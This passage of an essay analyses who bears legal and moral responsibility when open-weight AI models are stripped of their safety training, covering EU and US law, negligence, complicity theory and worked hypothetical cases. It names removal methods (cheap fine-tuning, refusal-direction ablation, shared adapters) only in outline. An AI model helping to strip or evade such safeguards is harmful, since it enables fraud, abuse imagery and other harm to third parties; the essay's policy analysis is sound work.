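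The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. The amount of computing is a reasonable indicator of whether somebody has made a model more capable, but a poor one of whether they have made it less safe, since fine-tuning with about a millionth of the original computing, as in this example, can be enough to remove safety training. The underlying test mentions systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle treat the producer of a dangerous model without its safety training as a provider despite the small amount of computing, though its FAQ suggests that it doesn't plan to. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

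For the 24-billion-parameter model, the releaser therefore needs a copyright policy and a training summary, while the modifier has no obligations. Nobody has to check whether the derivative refuses harmful requests or record that it has stopped refusing them. Modifiers who crossed the threshold would mostly have to document their own changes.

The position is different for a model with systemic risk. The Commission gives safety duties to large-scale modifiers because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how their modifications change the risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. The guidelines don't say so, but a company that publishes the weights of such a model should presumably treat the removal of its safety training as one of the risks it has to assess. The one-third threshold never applies to that company. According to Orrick's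 *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life. The company behind Alder would therefore be responsible for a version without refusals that it published itself, even though the novelist would not be responsible for publishing an identical one.

The hospital's Alder-Clinic could eventually fall under the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, which include some medical ones. Under those rules, anyone who turns an existing system into a high-risk one takes over as provider. The original provider must provide the new one with information and access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be used that way. But the July amendment postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

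### The ban on systems that make sexual images

One new EU rule deals directly with missing safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

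A provider breaks the rule if its system's purpose is to make the banned material. A provider also breaks the rule if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation's preamble lists refusal training, cleaning the training data, filters and ways to report abuse as examples of safeguards. Users break the rule only if they make the banned material, so someone who draws landscapes with a poorly safeguarded image generator does not break it.

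The original releaser is thus responsible for what people can easily do with its system roughly as published, and much less responsible for what they can do after altering it heavily. Adapters are a difficult case because training one is arguably a significant technical modification, but downloading and loading a stranger's takes very little effort. If loading one doesn't count as a significant modification, a releaser would have to guard against adapters that nobody has made yet.

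The ban may not apply to the person who made the adapter either. It covers AI systems, and an adapter is only a component of one. In addition, "placing on the market" in the AI Act means supply in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free, and a hobbyist who shares a file may not be acting commercially.

Providers must also respond when they learn that people are getting around their safeguards. The preamble limits this duty to steps that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can block the technique people are using, but one that has published the weights can do little more than release a better version and ask hosting sites to remove the worst adapters.

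### Compensation from 9 December 2026

A victim who wants compensation may care less about the AI Act than about the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software and AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that day to write it into national law. Existing open models stay under the old rules, but a substantially modified product counts as a new one, so a new derivative of an old model could come under the new rules.

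Much of the harm that people associate with stripped models falls outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. A company that loses files to a hacker can't claim. Neither can someone who loses savings to a scam, because financial loss alone isn't covered. A person who becomes ill after strangers share fake sexual images of them might have a claim.

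The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to an open repository doesn't by itself count as commercial. The crime novelist, the volunteer who converts models and most non-profit organisations are therefore probably exempt. If a company builds a hobbyist's model into a product and sells it, an injured customer can claim from the company but not from the hobbyist.

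It is less clear whether a large company that publishes weights for free is exempt. Supply can be commercial even when it is free, and the directive gives products from a sponsorship campaign as an example. Alibaba sells cloud computing and gives away Qwen, so a claimant could argue that the free models promote the paid service. The company that commissioned a model with its safety training removed and sold access to it would have a much weaker case for exemption. Anyone who has a product made for them also counts as a manufacturer, so that company could be liable along with the producer it paid.

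A claimant then has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Against the original releaser, the claimant might argue that refusals that anyone can remove for a few dollars were never adequate. If a court agreed, the directive wouldn't let the releaser reduce its liability by blaming the third party who removed the refusals. The releaser also couldn't use the defence that nobody could have discovered the problem, since researchers have been publishing on it for years. The releaser would reply that the public can't expect a product to remain safe after somebody has deliberately disabled its safeguards. The releaser's argument seems the stronger one if the model refused reliably when released, but no court has yet had the chance to apply the new rules.

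The releaser could also argue that the defect appeared only after release, when someone else modified the model. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the new version. Two parts of this rule don't fit open models well.

Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, the directive counts a modification as "substantial" only if it increases the risk or creates a new hazard, and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. Removing safety training usually increases the risk. But a releaser that has tested a stripped version of its own model, as OpenAI did, has foreseen the change. Read literally, the definition could make it harder for a careful releaser to pass responsibility to the derivative's producer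 than for one that never considered the problem. A court could avoid this by relying on the directive's preamble, which describes substantial modifications more loosely and doesn't mention foresight.

The other is the meaning of "control". A manufacturer controls a modification if it authorises or consents to it, and an open licence gives everybody permission to modify the model. If a court treated this as authorisation, the releaser could lose the defence that the defect came later. Under the preamble, manufacturers don't consent to an added component just by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it, but an open licence goes further by giving permission.

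A licence that banned removing safeguards would help the releaser here, but it would apparently also disqualify the model from the AI Act's open-source exemption. A company that expects to be sued is probably still better off with the ban, despite the extra paperwork.

### California's attempt to cover derivatives

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) came closest to making the original developer responsible for derivative models that others make. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but it shows what such a rule would involve.

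The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Examples included mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have barred release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. The developer's safety plan would have had to describe how its tests accounted for later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. This would have required something like the worst-case tests that OpenAI later ran voluntarily.

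Somebody who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on the same duties as its original developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible. Under the EU's approach to smaller models, by contrast, nobody is responsible for how a small modification affects safety.

The bill also limited the developer's responsibility. Developers had to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, so they did not have to recall downloaded weights, which would be impossible. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's release had not caused or materially enabled.

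The drafting had at least one serious flaw. The clause on fine-tuned derivatives covered copies whose fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it would have excluded the cheap fine-tunes that make up nearly all models stripped of their safety training. A separate clause still covered modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, which arguably include refusal-direction ablation. The legislators can hardly have meant to treat the two methods differently, and a court would have had to decide whether to correct the wording.

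### The state laws that followed

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, drops the category of derivative models. It applies to "frontier" models, again those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and mainly requires transparency. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't forbid dangerous releases or impose a duty of care over derivatives like the one in SB 1047.

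SB 53 does not cover hobbyists, even if they fine-tune a frontier model. The law adds the computing used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training, so the derivative may count as a frontier model. But a person is a "frontier developer" only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing to reach the law's threshold for a frontier model themselves. The 24-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is also outside the law, because its training used only about a hundredth of that threshold. Training gpt-oss-120b seems to have used less than a tenth, so it is probably outside too.

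SB 53 may still apply to derivatives indirectly. It defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, and catastrophic risk to include any foreseeable and material risk that deployment will contribute to certain disasters. A large developer that publishes weights can expect others to remove the safety training, so an honest assessment should cover that risk. However, the law requires the developer only to describe and follow an approach to such risks, and lets it decide how much risk to accept.

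SB 53 is stricter in one respect than SB 1047, the bill it replaced. SB 1047 would have excused harm from information that was available from any source other than a covered model or its derivatives, and that source could have included a smaller open model. SB 53 excludes only information that is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, meaning any broadly trained, adaptable AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk by pointing out that a rival's model already gives the same answers. This partly avoids the problem that the baseline for marginal risk moves as other models are released.

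New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois will add annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Like SB 53, both laws focus on the largest companies, so someone producing a derivative model at home would have no duties under them. Audits could matter for derivatives if auditors ask whether a company has tested its model with the refusals removed.

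### Negligence

American victims can also sue for negligence, which doesn't depend on any AI statute. The directive leaves the equivalent national rules in Europe in place. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly, and so caused the harm.

A well-known test of carelessness comes from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a precaution is necessary if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

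B < P × L

Suppose that filtering biological material out of a model's training data would cost $1 million and would reduce the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in ten thousand. The expected saving is $5 million, so it would be careless not to filter. If the disaster would cost $5 billion, the expected saving is only $500,000, and the developer could reasonably decide against filtering. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probability. But if a precaution costs little, as testing a copy with its safety training removed does, even a low probability of disaster may be enough to make skipping it careless.

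A plaintiff can fairly easily show that misuse was foreseeable, because producers of derivative models strip the safety training from nearly every popular open model. The releaser's next defence is that somebody else chose to remove it and a third person chose to commit a crime. A deliberate crime often breaks the legal connection between an earlier careless act and the harm, but it may not when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. American courts have held a landlord liable for an attack on a tenant after security lapsed in a building where attacks had already happened. But a landlord has a special relationship with tenants, whereas a company that publishes weights has none with a stranger whom a hacker later targets. Courts are usually reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers from criminals.

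Causation may be an even bigger obstacle. The claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's action, which is close to proving marginal risk. The claim against the releaser is weak if the attacker could have used another open model, or got the same help from the original model by rewording the request. On the evidence so far, this would often be true in hacking cases.

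The producer of a stripped model is closer to the harm than the original releaser and removed the safeguard on purpose, so a claim against the producer should be easier. But if a hundred producers had each published a stripped copy, each could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used someone else's. A court might well reject this argument, since accepting it would leave the victim with nobody to sue. No court appears to have ruled on a claim against either a producer or a releaser.

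### Federal plans

The US government has so far chosen to leave open models alone. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, describes a framework that officials discussed with AI companies on 4 August. The framework asks developers of the most capable closed American models, judged by hacking ability, to submit them for government testing before release. The testing is voluntary, although executives said skipping it would be risky. Open-weight models from American companies are exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption.

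The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. Testing before release matters more for open models, because nobody can recall them. Under this framework, the government would test a hacking capability when a closed model first had it, but would not test the open model that matched it a few months later. Ramkumar describes the administration's aim as making AI safe without slowing innovation, and the exemption mainly serves to avoid slowing innovation.

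Congress could increase or reduce releasers' responsibility for derivative models. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If that duty covered foreseeable modifications, it would revive much of SB 1047 at national level. Blocking an open model would have little effect unless it happened before release. The same draft would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would suspend them for three years. A safety group criticised that draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, even SB 53's indirect duty to consider derivatives could disappear.

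### How the rules divide responsibility

The table sets out what each set of rules requires of the people involved. "Commercial" includes free supply in the course of a business.

| Rules | Original releaser | Modifier | Redistributor | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Copyright policy and data summary; safety duties only with systemic risk | None below a third of the original computing | None for copying or converting | None |
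| AI Act: ban on sexual imagery, since 2 December 2026 | Must have adequate safeguards against easy, foreseeable misuse | Banned from commercially supplying a system for this purpose | Unclear | Banned from using a system for this purpose |
| Product Liability Directive, for products after 9 December 2026 | Liable if supply was commercial and the model was defective | Liable as manufacturer if the change was substantial and supply commercial | May be liable if commercial and unable to name a supplier | Not covered |
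| SB 1047, vetoed | Reasonable care over the model and its derivatives | None below 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | None | None |
| SB 53 | Reports, and a risk plan for large companies, above 10^26 operations | None without using that much computing personally | None | None |
| US negligence law | Possible, but causation is hard to prove | Possible, and easier to prove | Possible, if careless | Liable for harm they cause |

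Redistributors have the fewest clear duties, though three accounts made half of the repackaged stripped models that 10a Labs counted. The AI Act concentrates on whoever first puts a model on the market, and converting a file takes very little computing. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person can ask a commercial distributor to identify a manufacturer or other responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier. If the distributor doesn't do so within a month, the person can claim compensation from it. A volunteer who converts models for free isn't a distributor in this sense. In practice, hosting platforms' rules and model licences restrain redistributors more than legislation does.

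Victims would also struggle to find the right person to sue, because many producers use pseudonyms and a model's origin is often hard to trace after one or two merges. Few of these producers are likely to have enough money to pay for serious harm. The original releaser is easy to identify and can usually pay, so it will tend to be the defendant even when somebody else did more to cause the harm. If an injured person can't get compensation from anyone under the directive, EU countries may compensate them through a public or industry scheme, but they don't have to set one up.

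## Is the original releaser morally responsible for what others make?

People can be morally at fault for harm even when they aren't legally liable for it, so gaps in legal liability don't settle whether the releaser is morally responsible. A company that publishes a capable model usually shares some responsibility for the harm people do with versions whose safety training has been removed. Its share is usually much smaller than that of the person who does the harm, and it may still have been right to publish the weights.

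### The argument, premise by premise

The case for holding the releaser responsible has four premises:

1. The releaser foresees that other people will publish versions of its model without the safety training.
2. Those versions could not exist if it had not released the model.
3. It could have withheld the model or changed it.
4. Anyone who knowingly enables harm without sufficient justification shares responsibility for it.

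The argument supports blaming the releaser only if it also shows that the releaser lacked a justification. Without that step, it shows at most that the releaser owes people an explanation.

A company that releases a popular chat model can't plausibly say that it didn't expect others to make versions without its safety training, even if it didn't know who would make them. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses executives who plead ignorance after a disaster. The plea fails if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they couldn't have predicted the particular mistake.

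Foreseeing that others will remove a model's safety training is different from foreseeing harm, though. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls verifiable examples of modifiers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification led to the harm, but it mentions that modified image generators have made deepfakes more realistic. The releaser of an image generator can therefore foresee harm with more confidence than the releaser of a modest chat model.

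The release of Alder was necessary for Alder-Free, which is by definition a stripped version of Alder, but it may not have been necessary for anything that people do with Alder-Free. Someone who commits fraud with Alder-Free, for example, might have managed it with another model.

The releaser could always have withheld the model. Whether it could have made the model safer depends on the danger, because filtering the training data works for some biological risks but may not work for hacking. Companies sometimes say that competition left them no choice. Thompson takes such claims to mean that people disliked their options, and asks which options were realistically available. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI took a middle option between withholding the model and publishing it at once. According to Tse and colleagues, it let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published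 the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The moral principle in the last premise is the easiest to dispute. Knife makers know that a few of their knives will be used in murders, and hardly anyone blames them. The principle can allow for this, because kitchens need knives and murderers have plenty of other weapons. But it then depends heavily on what counts as "sufficient justification", and "shares responsibility" could mean anything from a very small share to an equal one.

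### Causing, enabling and complicity

A person who commits fraud with Alder-Free causes the victim's loss. The company enabled the fraud by supplying something the fraudster used. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a way to judge how far enabling makes someone complicit. Many of their examples come from aid work, where helping the hungry can also mean supplying a warlord.

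Their later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. The contribution must be causal, or at least potentially causal. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal and bears full responsibility. Someone who only pardons a wrong afterwards may be less than complicit, because they contributed nothing to it.

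By this definition, a releaser is complicit in wrongs committed with its model's derivatives, but so are many other suppliers. Lepora and Goodin therefore treat complicity as a matter of degree. A contribution counts for more if the wrong could not have happened without it, if it came late in the chain of events, and if the contributor could not reverse it. Publishing weights comes early in the chain but is irreversible. How essential the release was depends on which other models the wrongdoer could have used.

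The essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their formula for an accomplice's blame. In slightly simplified notation it is

blame = (R × W × C) + (R × S)

Here W is how bad the wrong is and C is the size of the accomplice's contribution. R is how responsible the accomplice was for contributing, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew that the act was wrong. S is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

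Suppose a fraud has a badness of 10. A releaser with R = 0.8, C = 0.2 and no shared purpose (S = 0) scores 1.6. A producer who strips the model at the fraudster's request, with R = 1, C = 0.4 and S = 5, scores 9. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure these quantities precisely. But under the formula, a releaser that doesn't share the criminal's purpose is less to blame, though it may still bear some blame. Someone who was forced to contribute, or could not have known they were contributing, has R = 0 and bears no blame.

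Complicity in this sense can be the right choice. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. By contrast, Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy. On his view, a releaser with a good enough justification would not be an accomplice.

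This disagreement is partly about words. Lepora and Goodin's lower threshold has a practical advantage because, under it, people should recognise early that they have "a case to answer". A releaser would ideally recognise this before promising anyone the weights.

### Somebody else chose to do the harm

At least two other people usually make decisions between a release and a crime, one to remove the model's safety training and another to misuse the model. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a later person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the earlier person of criminal responsibility, provided the later person intends to exploit the situation and the two aren't acting together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, discusses this rule and its critics. Applied to morality, the rule would mean that the releaser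 did not cause the crime and so isn't responsible for it on the ground of having caused it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré defends the idea with the example of a student who passes an exam. A parent, a teacher and whoever paid the grant all made this possible, but the success belongs specially to the student. Without a limit like this, people would have to share their successes and failures with everyone who had ever helped them. The idea also fits how people ordinarily think. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on psychological experiments and finds good support for Hart and Honoré's emphasis on choice.

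The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that the more expectable a later act is, whether voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. People strip the safety training from nearly every popular open-weight model, so that act is very expectable.

But Feinberg also considered how strongly the earlier person pushed the later one to act. If a slight push was enough, most of the explanation lies in the person who acted. Publishing weights doesn't push anyone towards fraud, so this part of Feinberg's view favours the releaser.

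The purpose of safety training is a harder problem for the objection. Honoré describes someone who wrongfully blocks a path, forcing a walker to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible. If a passer-by throws the walker in, most people would blame the passer-by, because being attacked seems to be a different risk from slipping. But developers train models to refuse harmful requests largely because some people will misuse them on purpose, so they can't treat deliberate misuse as a different risk.

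Even if Hart and Honoré are right about causation, the releaser can still be complicit. Honoré notes that the law often holds people responsible for giving others the opportunity to do harm, even when nobody would naturally say they caused the harm. Other people's choices therefore reduce the releaser's responsibility, probably by a lot, but don't remove it.

### A model is only a tool

Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people involved with an open-source program for making deepfakes (*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, 2022). One said that blaming the project was "like blaming the people that make the paint and the canvas". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, has a similar view of licences: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too" (quoted in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open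 source project from being used for evil*, 2022). If tools are morally neutral, a releaser is responsible for defects in its model but not for what people choose to do with it.

The people in the study didn't treat their own tool as neutral. They banned users who asked for help making pornography. One of them thought built-in restrictions would stop a lot of people from misusing the program, although very good programmers could remove them. The design of a tool affects who can do harm with it and how easily, and a company that trains its model to refuse harmful requests has already accepted this.

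Widder and colleagues also found that a project leader had learned from crash reports about pornographic uses of the software. The leader tried to ignore these uses because the reports helped to improve the software. A paint manufacturer rarely knows such things about its customers.

Still, a company that publishes a model for general use is less to blame than one that builds a model for crime, because it doesn't share the fraudster's purpose. AI Frontiers makes a similar distinction when it accepts restrictions on technology that is designed for unlawful misuse or has no other plausible use.

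According to Stack Overflow, the Free Software Foundation argues that a licence could not effectively prohibit even the use of software for torture, because nobody could enforce the prohibition. That is a fair criticism of relying on licences, but a company can withhold a model or filter its training data without enforcing anything against its users.

### Someone else would have released a similar model

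One leader of the deepfake project thought that people had probably used it to try to influence an election, but said they would otherwise have used another app. If this excuse were fully valid, anyone whose contribution was replaceable would bear no responsibility.

Thompson calls the defense that the harm would have happened anyway the excuse from alternative cause, and objects that if it clears one person, it clears everyone else in turn. Suppose three companies publish equally capable models. Each can truthfully say that criminals would have had such a model anyway, so under this excuse none of them would be responsible for what all three knowingly made possible. Honoré gives the example of two hunters who independently shoot the same person at the same moment. Each can say the victim would have died anyway, but both are clearly responsible.

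The excuse is even weaker if the criminal used only one of the three models. Honoré also describes a victim who swallows a lethal dose of poison but dies of a wound before the poison takes effect. The wound caused the death, even though the poison would have been enough. In the same way, only the model that the criminal used contributed to the crime.

Replaceability matters more when deciding whether a release was justified. If a comparable model is already public and its safety training is just as easy to remove, withholding another one prevents very little harm and gives up all its benefits. Expecting a rival to publish soon is a weaker reason to release, because the rival may expect the same of the releaser. A delay of a few months can also give defenders time to fix weaknesses. The releaser of the most capable open model can't claim to be replaceable until somebody else catches up. The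 replaceability objection can therefore show that a release was justified or added little harm, but it can't show that nobody is responsible.

### The benefits outweigh the harm

Under this objection, unlike the other three, the releaser did contribute to some harm but was right to release the model. AI Frontiers compares AI to fire, noting that people "shared it widely while writing fire codes" instead of locking it away. It bases its case for open models on benefits such as privacy and adaptability.

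The objection succeeds if the benefits are large enough, and weighing them against the probable harm is the right way to find out. But the benefits justify only the harm that was necessary to obtain them. If a developer could have filtered dangerous biology out of the training data and kept nearly all the benefits, those benefits don't excuse leaving it in.

The benefits and harms also fall on different people. A hospital may get better summaries of its notes while a stranger loses their savings to a scam. The releaser decides for both, often with a commercial interest in the decision. AI Frontiers asks for confident evidence of harm before any restriction, and the people who bear the risk could reasonably ask for equally good evidence of the benefits.

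A justified releaser doesn't deserve blame, but Lepora and Goodin maintain that a lesser evil is still an evil. The releaser therefore has a reason to keep doing what little it can to reduce the harm after publication.

### How responsibility divides among many hands

Thompson introduced the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the idea to machine learning, where developers often build on software that other people wrote. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that nobody in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of the system or controls the whole chain.

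A releaser's responsibility does not shrink just because another person redistributes the model, so responsibility can't be a fixed amount that people share out. If it were, a releaser, a producer, a redistributor and a user might have a quarter each, and a stranger who converted a file and redistributed it would reduce the releaser's share to a fifth.

Compensation works roughly by dividing a fixed sum, the victim's loss, among the people responsible. But each person's blame depends on what they did, what they knew and what else they could have done, so two hunters can both be fully responsible for one death. Sharing responsibility with more people therefore doesn't by itself reduce anyone's blame.

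Thompson recommends describing outcomes more precisely. Thousands of people contribute to "harm from open models", but only one company decided to publish Alder without testing a stripped copy. Braham and van Hees call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. They distinguish this from a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome at all. A crime committed with a stripped model is usually a case of fragmentation:

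| Person | What they are responsible for | What makes them more blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Original releaser | Making the model's abilities permanently available | Skipping a cheap test, or ignoring a bad result |
| Producer | Removing the refusals | Knowing that a particular customer plans to do harm |
| Redistributor | Making the stripped model easier to run | Seeking out stripped models instead of converting everything |
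| User | The crime itself | Intending serious harm |

The redistributor's part is easy to overlook. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between releasing a model and making it accessible, and a redistributor can make a model accessible after its safety training has been removed.

When many people contribute to an outcome, they can also overlook their own part in it. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, notes that people who bear some of the responsibility are less likely to see that they do. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a similar pattern among engineers, who may accept responsibility only for the components they directly control and ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

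Defenders of open release often emphasise that others have responsibilities too. "Risk management is a shared task," AI Frontiers writes. Banks, laboratories and others do have their own duties, but these don't replace the releaser's, because only the releaser can filter the data for the main training run. AI Frontiers includes developers who "scrub their datasets and train refusal behaviors" among those who should manage the risk. Tse and colleagues also want safeguards at every stage, but treat it as an open question who is responsible when someone modifies a model to do harm.

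### The duty to anticipate, test and warn

A duty to look ahead differs from blame because it applies before anyone has been hurt. Thompson argues that after a disaster with many contributors, blaming individuals often accounts for only part of the harm. Organisations should therefore give particular people the job of spotting and correcting dangerous arrangements. These people need enough independence to resist pressure and enough knowledge to recognise a problem.

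A company can follow this advice by giving someone outside the product team the power to stop a release. No one can supervise thousands of strangers in the same way, though hosting platforms come closest. Before publication, the releaser knows the model best and is the only one who can change or withhold it. It should therefore expect versions with the safety training removed, test one, and report what it finds.

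This duty is less controversial than blame. AI Frontiers opposes precautionary restrictions on open models, but says that governments could, if necessary, require leading developers to obtain outside evaluations before release and to document a decision that takes account of "known and foreseeable risks". People who disagree about whether OpenAI should have published gpt-oss could still agree that it was right to first test a version with its safety training removed.

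### Three cases

Suppose the company behind Alder strips the safety training from a copy before release and finds that the copy gives criminals little more help than existing models do. It publishes this finding along with the weights, and a fraudster later uses Alder-Free. The company foresaw this kind of misuse and contributed to it, so it is complicit in Lepora and Goodin's sense. But it probably isn't to blame, because it had good evidence that the added harm would be small. It also meets Tse and colleagues' standard for unrestricted release, which requires the remaining risk to be broadly acceptable for stripped versions as well as the original.

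The test gave the company more knowledge, which normally increases blame. But it would be perverse if a company could avoid blame by not testing, and Thompson does not excuse deliberate or negligent ignorance. Still, a company that has tested can no longer plead ignorance of what it found. If the stripped copy had offered serious help with a biological weapon and the company had published the weights anyway, it would deserve more blame than a company that had never tested.

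Now suppose the company had relied on safety training alone, and had published the weights after reporting that Alder refused a high percentage of harmful requests. Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, calls refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic", because it leaves the model's knowledge in place. A company could not be excused for not knowing this in 2026, though it might have been in 2022.

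Suppose a company releases a model's weights without testing a copy that has had its safety training removed, and someone uses such a copy to commit fraud. The company would be at fault for skipping a test it could easily have run even if nobody had been harmed. Whether it is also to blame for the fraud depends on what the test would have shown. If the copy would have passed, testing it would have given the company good reason to publish the weights anyway, and the victim would have been no better off. If the copy would have failed, the company missed a chance to prevent the harm. The company is more at fault if it reported only the released model's refusal rate, because that encourages other people to rely on a safeguard that may not last.

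The hospital technician is in a different position. Suppose training Alder-Clinic on clinical notes weakened its refusals, and a patient was hurt after someone followed advice that Alder would have declined to give. The technician weakened the refusals without knowing it. A hobbyist could reasonably be unaware that harmless training data can have this effect, but someone preparing a model for a hospital has more reason to find out. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that a modifier who has the weights may be better equipped to identify risks from their changes than one who works through an API.

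Blame depends largely on what the company told the technician. If Alder's model card warned that fine-tuning can weaken refusals and included a short test, the technician was careless to ignore it, and the company is less to blame because it did something useful. If the card gave only the refusal rate, the technician's ignorance is partly the company's fault.

Once the technician learns about the problem, ignorance no longer excuses leaving the model online. The technician should test Alder-Clinic, repair or withdraw it, and tell its users. That includes the student who merged it into Alder-Blend, if the technician can find out who that is.
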